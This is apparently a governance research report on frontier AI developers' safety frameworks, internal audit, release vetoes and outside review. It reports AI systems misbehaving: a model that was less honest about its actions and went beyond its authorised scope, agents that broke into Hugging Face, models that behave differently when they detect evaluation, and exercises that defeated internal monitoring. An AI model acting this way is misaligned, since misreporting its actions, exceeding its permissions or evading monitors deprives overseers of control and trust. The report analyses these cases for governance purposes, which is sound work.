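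Stelling and colleagues scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, with 0 per cent for no mention and 50 per cent for moderate coverage with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a company can identify exactly what it disagrees with.

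The median overall score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34 per cent. The median governance score was 20 per cent, and Anthropic again led, with 49 per cent. The table gives scores on the three criteria most relevant to independent checking, for the eight companies whose external audit score Stelling and colleagues discuss individually.

| Developer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
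|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% or less | 0% | 25% |

Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90 per cent for its board committee, the same as OpenAI. Both scored 0 for internal audit, as did Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic. None of the twelve companies scored above 25 per cent on all three criteria, and most of those with a strong commitment had made only one. OpenAI's framework gives a board committee the right to review management's safety decisions but provides no internal auditors to check the accuracy of the reports the committee receives. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promises yearly external audits but describes little oversight by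 its board.

The audit commitments are also narrower than the scores suggest. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept the risk low. G42's internal audits would likewise check compliance with its policy. Microsoft earned the highest internal audit score for stating that its framework falls under the company's ordinary governance, which includes independent internal audit. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether its auditors would examine AI risks and controls or only check whether procedures were followed.

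A score of 0 for internal audit means that a company's framework gives internal auditors no part in managing the most serious AI risks. The company may still have internal auditors. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are publicly listed, and Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard in such companies. If the department already exists, the board can extend its work, which is easier than creating a new one.

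Senior reviewers outside the audit function were rare too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0 for having an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions and oversees the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belongs with the people who decide or with those who challenge them. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. As a check on the officer's combined powers, the company promised a route to board members for complaints about the officer's own conduct.

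Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than behaviour, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. The scores also measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is well designed, so a promise of outside audits counts even if the company later picks weak auditors. The report discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's third place overall with some care, though readers can check the published reasoning.

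These results go out of date quickly. The table's figures for Anthropic are for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished scoring. Revisions can also weaken a framework. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version, from August 2025, left out. Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless they have a log of the changes.

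A company that matched the best commitment made by any of the twelve on every criterion would score 75 per cent for governance, compared with 39 per cent for analysing risks. This suggests that the gaps in governance are not mainly due to missing knowledge. Companies can learn from the long experience of boards and auditors in other industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers. A less encouraging explanation is that companies behind the frontier can promise more because they face less pressure to keep their promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability.

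### What an internal auditor would examine

Gomez and colleagues credit Schuett's 2024 article in *Risk Analysis* with one of the first arguments that AI developers need an internal audit function. Schuett expected auditors to give assurance about organisational risks that tests of a model miss. He also expected friction with release schedules, a shortage of people with the right technical skills, and difficulty keeping auditors independent in fast-moving companies still led by their founders.

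Gomez and colleagues propose a set of designs based on this argument. Their auditors begin with a risk, such as criminals using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and trace the ways it could happen. They then identify the controls meant to prevent the harm along each path: the test that measures the model's hacking ability, the filter that blocks dangerous answers, the monitoring that detects misuse, the team that responds to it, and the decision to release. Any of these controls could be audited. In an illustrative plan, the auditors spend 100 days on the hacking test, then 100 on the filter and 80 on the response team.

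When auditors examine a single control, they check whether its design is adequate and whether it works in practice. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company's logs do not keep enough of a flagged conversation for investigators to learn what went wrong, because the ordinary retention rule deletes the data too early. The auditors rate the finding, recommend a longer retention period, and record who in management must fix the problem and by when. They later ask for evidence that the fix is in place. A test of the model's abilities would never reveal this problem, though the problem could prevent the company from learning anything from an attack.

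Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing the model shows the danger most directly, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of access controls, logs and incident response last longer, and ordinary security auditors can do much of the work. Governance audits are the cheapest because they consist largely of interviews and document reviews, and their findings stay valid for longer because decision rights change slowly.

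Because governance audits are cheap, a developer may be tempted to start with them and go no further. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Investigators found that the company had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but had not fixed known weaknesses in its software. An auditor who had read only the policies might have been satisfied. An auditor who reviews a release decision should therefore also check at least a sample of the technical evidence that the decision-makers relied on.

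### Employees, contractors or both

A developer can employ its internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or keep a chief audit executive and some staff who bring in specialists as needed. Gomez and colleagues call this mixed arrangement co-sourcing, and they rate the difficulties of each option as follows.

| Staffing | Doubts about independence | Gaps in expertise | Exposure of secrets | Cost and rigidity |
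|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, because hardly any internal audit functions for advanced AI risks exist. Employees know the systems, can track a fix over several years and work within the company's existing security, but outsiders may feel that the company is checking its own work. An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other industries, but it knows less about the technology. If it also sells the developer consultancy or software, it has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

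Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which a permanent chief audit executive can call on outside specialists. Their argument is convincing on secrecy, because the specialists can work from answers that internal staff have checked while the most sensitive files stay with a few employees. But the specialists then depend on those employees. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. Specialists who work this way add expertise and some credibility, but can be misled by a mistaken or incomplete answer. Co-sourcing also requires a clear rule about who is responsible for each finding, or both groups may assume that the other is following it up.

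A company that outsources internal audit can bring it in-house later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mixed arrangement, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. A young AI developer with no auditors could do the same, provided the firm it hires reports to the board from the start.

### Keeping up with releases

Internal auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, moderate ones every one to two years and low-risk ones every two to three. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so more than three would come out between yearly audits. The dangers also change between audits. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people using its model still directed the operations closely, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI carried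 out most of the operation.

Each additional audit takes weeks of preparation, interviews and reporting, and much of the burden falls on the safety and engineering staff whose work the auditors want to protect. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent audits for the models and any area that has just had a serious failure. They also recommend that the board revisit the audit plan during the year, perhaps every quarter, which takes far less work than extra audits.

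One proposal for sudden problems is a quick review that gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That is still roughly a third to a half of the 110 days between releases, so internal auditors will seldom be able to judge a launch before it happens. They are better able to check whether the last few launches followed the rules, and whether the safety team had the time, information and influence it was supposed to have. The safety team or an outside evaluator has to examine the new model.

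### Access to secrets

Internal audit is supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information, but an AI developer has good reason to limit how many people can reach its most valuable files. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues propose giving each auditor only the access the task requires. General auditors could read policies, governance papers and personnel records through the company's normal systems. A smaller group of technical auditors could examine weights, test results and records of security incidents in a *clean room*, a computing environment with no outside network connection and no way to export data.

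In the strictest version, an auditor works in a secure room at the developer's headquarters, on a machine with its clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled, while the system logs every action. A developer can also limit how long the auditor has access and how many queries they can send. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

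These controls protect the developer against a careless or dishonest auditor, but they also give whoever runs them power over the audit. If the security team reports to the managers under review, those managers might learn from the logs which files the auditor opened and guess what the auditor suspects. They could also refuse an access request as too sensitive, or delay it until after the launch. A developer could reduce this risk by having the chief audit executive approve access requests, keeping the logs away from the teams under audit, and sending any refusal to the board.

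Some limits will remain, and the auditors' conclusions should reflect them. Auditors distinguish between *reasonable assurance*, which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, and *limited assurance*, which they can give after fewer checks or with restricted access. An auditor who has seen only summaries of a model's test results can offer limited assurance at most, and needs to tell the board this before the board relies on the report to approve a release.

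## Advice, veto and override: who can stop a release

Whether an auditor's warning about thin evidence delays a launch depends on who must approve the launch, who can veto it, and who can override a veto. Developers seldom specify this. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they scored use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that readers cannot tell who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

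### Five degrees of power

The table ranks the powers a reviewer might have over a release, from weakest to strongest.

| Reviewer's power | Who has to make the case | If the reviewer is silent or late |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted | The reviewer must persuade the manager | The release goes ahead |
| Answered in writing | The reviewer must state an objection, and the manager must give reasons for going ahead anyway | The release goes ahead and the manager owes no reply |
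| Delay for a set time | The reviewer must show that more time would help | The release keeps its date |
| Veto subject to override | The manager must satisfy the reviewer, or persuade someone higher up to override | The release waits if it needs the reviewer's signature, and otherwise goes ahead |
| Final veto | The manager must satisfy the reviewer | The same as for a veto subject to override |

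A company can give a reviewer a veto by requiring their signature before release, or by releasing the model unless they object by a deadline. Under the signature rule, a manager who wants to launch has to supply the evidence in good time. Under the objection rule, a manager can probably get the model released by handing over the test results on the last afternoon, when the reviewer has too little time to review them.

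Under a signature rule, a slow or overworked reviewer can hold up a harmless product without giving any reason. Companies can set a deadline, but they then have to say what a missed deadline means. If it counts as consent, the reviewer can stop a release only by objecting in time, as under an objection rule.

The weaker powers still have some effect. A manager who must explain in writing why a bad test result does not matter may find that hard to do. A two-week delay can matter a good deal when the launch date is tied to a conference, though the same manager still makes the decision when the delay ends.

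### OpenAI's chain of approval

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group may recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. Its recommendation then goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

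OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say on the group's own decisions. Leadership can decide without the group, since OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster". The group's role is therefore "consulted" on the scale above. OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning and to publish its own reasons for major releases, but it does not promise to disclose when leadership has rejected the group's advice.

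The group has more influence when it classifies a model. OpenAI requires special safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under this version of the framework, OpenAI reports that the group found neither model reached High in any category. After such a finding, the special safeguards aren't required, so the group can do more to clear a model than to stop one.

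Outsiders know little about the people who give this advice. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the framework, so outsiders could not tell how many of them were also responsible for launches. The group also depends on staff who prepare the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team that July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI disputes this.

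The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The committee gained firmer authority in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, consented on conditions. Under those conditions, the committee stayed with the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Kolter may observe meetings of the company's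 board but is not a member.

The committee has a real veto, but it has to object to use it. The agreements let it stop a release but don't require it to approve every one, so a model goes out if the committee does nothing. Its members are part-time directors whom company leaders brief on the safety results, and they can object only to what they understand in time. California's attorney general is evidently still unsatisfied with the company's conduct. As ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

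OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for signs during training that a model is breaking out of its permitted environment. A likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue the work, whereas doubts in the Safety Advisory Group lead only to a recommendation. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

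OpenAI has said it wants to move further in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before outside release. But it said only that the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Managers who must obtain a review, but not from any particular reviewer, keep considerable control over its outcome.

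Managers also have more say over the rules themselves, and a power to stop releases that breach a rule is weaker if managers can change the rule first. The advisory group comments on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, allows the group and several executives to propose amendments, while the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", wording that does not require their approval.

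### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model could go ahead. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. The Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors. Neither body had to approve an ordinary release, but advance notice gave the board a chance to intervene.

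Of the roles at the three companies, the officer is the closest to a named safety reviewer who signs off on releases. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan would have understood the evidence better than almost any outsider, though he had also helped make the models he was approving.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model with certain kinds of dangerous capabilities would become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. The framework's examples of such bodies were the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Because this rule requires sign-off, it is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement for its advisory group. But Shane Legg,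 a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, and the framework does not specify which council decides if they disagree.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who approves | What the board can do | Where the roles overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person they designate | A committee can halt the release | The chief executive runs the business, appoints the advisers and approves |
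| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Technical teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns of the decision before it takes effect | The officer also held a senior research post |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Teams preparing the safety case | One or more company councils | Not set out | Senior research managers help lead the councils |

In all three companies, then, someone responsible for building or selling the model also approves it. Fama and Jensen would ask whether anyone else has a real say in the decision. OpenAI's board committee has the strongest formal claim to a real say, because it can stop a launch and its members do not run the company.

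### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

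The evidence came from internal tests. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, says the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. But it was better at finishing demanding work without help and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets obstacles.

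Both accounts attribute the decision to the company. Neither states whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, whether Altman made the final decision, whether the board committee took part, or whether any senior manager wanted to go ahead. If no senior manager did, the shelving is evidence that OpenAI's managers will act on bad test results, but it does not show whether a reviewer could have stopped managers who disagreed.

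Circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to hold back. It had added two other models to its range the week before and had more on the way, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It was also under scrutiny after its models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. A company with one product and no recent scandal would have had more reason to launch. Still, OpenAI gave up a more capable model just before an event where it has often presented new ones.

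The published thresholds don't explain well why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but not its successor. OpenAI withheld the successor because of a judgement about its behaviour. Honesty about actions and respect for limits are not among the three kinds of capability that the Preparedness Framework tracks, though they could bear on whether a dangerous model's safeguards are adequate. Astra triggered the strictest published rule, which requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks, kept many Astra workloads paused, and let others run under its strictest security. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI released the model after satisfying itself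 that the conditions were met.

### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

A rule agreed in advance can partly substitute for a reviewer, because people who object to a release can cite the rule without having to win the argument again. Anthropic's earlier policies, for example, committed it to hold back more powerful models if the required safeguards were not ready and temporary measures could not make up the difference. The commitment was slightly less absolute than its reputation suggested, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed the same danger threshold without comparable protection.

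In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

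The argument depends on *marginal risk*, the danger that one company adds to what its rivals already create. Measuring it is sensible, because if three other firms sell a model that can do the same harm, withdrawing a fourth may achieve little. But all four firms can reason this way about one another, and so carry on at a level of risk that none would have accepted alone. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause with tighter conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the minimum level of protection OpenAI must keep falls whenever the least careful developer lowers its own.

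Anthropic did add a check where it removed the rule. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve it, whereas before they only had to be told. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning in Risk Reports that assess overall as well as marginal risk, so it could, in the same report, declare the industry's risk unacceptable and explain why it is going ahead.

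This probably weakens the position of reviewers inside Anthropic. A reviewer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could once say that the policy required a pause. Now they have to argue about what rivals are doing and how much difference Anthropic makes, and managers will usually know more about both. The Trust's approval partly makes up for this, because its members do not profit from a launch. But managers write the first draft of the reasoning, and they need the Trust's approval only if that reasoning relies on marginal risk.

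### NASA's technical authority

After losing the space shuttle Columbia, NASA had to consider who should hold a veto. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the normal practice was to require proof that it was safe.

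The shuttle programme's managers controlled the schedule, the budget and the waivers that excused the shuttle from technical requirements. The investigators called for an independent technical authority that would set those requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

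NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers outside the programmes. It soon moved the authority to run through the heads of its field centres, with separate lines for engineering, safety and health. Under the rules that followed, a dispute between a programme manager and a technical authority goes up both chains of command until someone resolves it, with a final appeal to the Administrator, NASA's head. In the meantime, a manager who thinks it best for the programme may proceed at risk after informing the next level up. The investigators had asked for nearly a final veto on waivers, but NASA settled on a veto subject to override.

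In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overrode them because he reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and came back safely, though one safe flight proves little about the risk. The two objections were on the record, and everybody knew who had overruled them.

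Griffin's reasoning, which relied on the availability of a refuge, suggests a limit on overrides. An AI developer has a rough equivalent when it runs a model on its own computers and can withdraw it within hours, but it has none once it has published the weights. A company might reasonably let its chief executive override a reviewer in the first case but require the board's consent in the second. The investigators' point about waivers also applies, because OpenAI's framework lets leadership accept remaining risks itself, whereas the investigators would have had the technical authority decide whether to excuse a model from a requirement.

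### What a second approval adds

Requiring a second reviewer's approval can stop more unsafe releases, but it can also block more safe ones. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly passes 20 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, both pass an unsafe model 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. Both pass a safe one 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so 19 per cent of safe models are blocked. If the second reviewer simply copies the first, the error rates stay at 20 and 10 per cent.

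| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Both must approve, second copies the first half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Both must approve, second always copies the first | 20% | 10% |
| Either approval is enough, independent errors | 36% | 1% |

Suppose 10 of 100 models are unsafe, and one reviewer releases 2 of the unsafe models and blocks 9 of the safe ones. If a second, independent reviewer with the same error rates can also block releases, the number of unsafe models released falls to 0.4 on average, and the number of safe models blocked rises to about 17. The company loses roughly five safe releases for each unsafe one it prevents. That is worthwhile if the unsafe model could help cause a catastrophe, but not if it would only embarrass the company.

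In this example, copying does not change how many extra safe releases the company loses for each extra unsafe one it prevents. If the second reviewer copies the first half the time, both numbers halve. The company still pays the second reviewer's full fee, the review takes just as long, and the company may believe it is safer than it is.

In a worse case, which may be common for AI, two reviewers who rely on the same published tests could miss the same dangers but raise different false alarms. If their errors are identical on unsafe models and independent on safe ones, the company still releases 20 per cent of unsafe models and blocks 19 per cent of safe ones.

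The last row of the table shows the effect of an override by a board that looks only at models the reviewer has refused, has the same error rates as the reviewer, and releases the models it considers safe. An unsafe model gets out if the reviewer passes it, or if the reviewer refuses it and the board wrongly disagrees, so the chance of release is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36 per cent. That is higher than with no board, though far fewer safe models are blocked. The same calculation applies when a manager responds to a refusal by finding another reviewer. An override therefore makes a release safer only if whoever holds it also looks at some of the approvals, or is much better than the reviewer at spotting danger.

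These figures assume that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone. If each reviewer expects the other to catch mistakes and so passes about 45 per cent of unsafe models instead of 20 per cent, two independent reviewers will together pass about as many unsafe models as one careful reviewer did.

### Two people checking one output

Two-person rules also apply to the output of AI systems in use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require one for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. Whoever uses the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses, where EU or national law considers the requirement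 disproportionate.

It matters that the two people check the match separately, but that may not be enough, because both see the match that the software proposed. If the screen also shows a high confidence score, both start with a reason to agree with the software, so they will tend to make the same errors.

Hospitals have long faced the same problem, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks, about 1 per cent, were independent. In almost all the others, the first nurse shared information that primed the second, for example by stating the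 dose before the second had worked it out.

Where policy required a double check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to contain an error. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is compatible with a fair-sized benefit or a small harm. Where nurses chose to do a second check that policy did not require, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps people check more attentively when they have their own reason for doubt. The study observed ordinary work and did not assign the checks at random, so the nurses who asked for a second check may also have been more careful to begin with.

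Trained staff in the study rarely checked independently, even though their hospital required double-checking. The study recorded only 36 independent checks, too few to establish how well independent checking works. Two people working side by side under time pressure will naturally talk, and the first to speak tends to settle the answer. When two people review an AI system's output, software could prevent some of this by hiding the first person's verdict until the second has entered one, and by sometimes showing both people a case without the system's suggestion. For a model release, the second reviewer would have to choose and run some tests before reading the first reviewer's report, which takes longer and costs more than countersigning it.

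## What outside reviewers may see and publish

Outside reviewers can choose only tests that their access allows. The developer usually sets that access by deciding which versions of a model they may use, which records they may read, and which employees they may talk to and for how long. It may also have a say in what they publish.

### Evidence that managers select

A reviewer who owns no shares in the developer and has no wish to please it can still reach the wrong conclusion if a manager picks the evidence. Suppose a developer ran 20 tests of a safeguard, and the safeguard failed four. If a reviewer has time to examine only five tests and draws them at random from the full list, she has about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If the manager picks the five, she may find none. Even an honest manager may send the results that he understands best or that took the least work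 to tidy up.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depended on this kind of evidence. For METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a survey of how staff used its models, but the published text only summarised the results. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material.

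METR could still comment on the argument in public. In May 2026 it published its review of the section on automated AI research, along with an updated version of that review, and said it expected the public report to change in the ways the update anticipated (METR, 2026). It promised a further review if Anthropic made other changes that materially affected METR's opinions. Reviewers who work from the company's own material can judge whether the argument follows from it, but they can catch a missing fact only if they suspect it exists or are free to search for it.

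### Problems that arise before release

Much outside testing has focused on models nearly ready for sale. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given evaluators early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas including deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Across the industry, evaluators' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

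These tests measure how a model behaves during testing. Apollo Research warns that models increasingly show *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use and behave accordingly. A model also capable of deception could appear harmless to an evaluator and then act differently with customers. Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access.

If engineers keep training a model on the cases it failed until it passes, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to recognise the test. An evaluator who sees only the final version can't easily tell which. Access to the training data and to *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, can help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a method for checking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the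 developer's intentions).

Developers also use their models internally before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release does not manage the risk adequately, because they can be dangerous before then. Internal use also produces evidence of rare behaviour that a short test would probably miss. If a model tries to evade its monitors in one session out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 test sessions has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. The logs of a million internal sessions should contain about 100 cases.

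METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a researcher from METR and another from the non-profit Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Testing a finished model could not have revealed them, because they were in the companies' monitoring systems.

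Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn, but gives two reasons for involving outsiders anyway. First, an outsider can examine sensitive records and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without exposing its secrets. Second, detecting scheming is not part of building or selling a product, so one organisation can gather the necessary experts and spread their work over several developers. Apollo acknowledges that the second reason holds only if outside review of training becomes normal across the industry. Apollo also offers such reviews, so it has an interest in developers accepting its argument.

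### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an outside review need to know what conclusions the reviewer's access can support. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

| Level | Access and time | What an audit can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks, relying heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Baseline for all frontier developers |
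| 2 | Months, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company, including whether it followed its own procedures | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Broad enough to examine the company's systems and processes with few untested assumptions | That most forms of concealment are unlikely | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to test even the remaining assumptions | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

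Level 1 was the highest level reached in practice when the paper was written in January 2026. For higher levels, the paper proposes letting auditors interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, with more access for audits that claim more assurance. It recommends that auditors look at the whole organisation, because a reviewer who studies one component may wrongly assume that the rest is sound. For instance, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while weak security at the company lets someone steal it and remove the safeguards.

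A favourable report at level 1 or 2 still assumes that the company has not set out to deceive its auditors, so the company cannot cite the report as proof that it did not. That assumption may be acceptable for most products, but it matters more when the company would lose billions by delaying a launch.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had to deal with incomplete records in the summer of 2026, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to break into Hugging Face. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

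If the three investigators had stopped after two days, they could have published an honest report based on an incomplete record. They avoided this because they noticed the gaps and OpenAI invited them back, though it had no evident obligation to do so. OpenAI also influenced which events they studied. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had defined the week of 7 to 13 July as in scope.

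The three investigators had more material than they could read in the time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt added that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More days on site would have helped, though perhaps not as much as more people.

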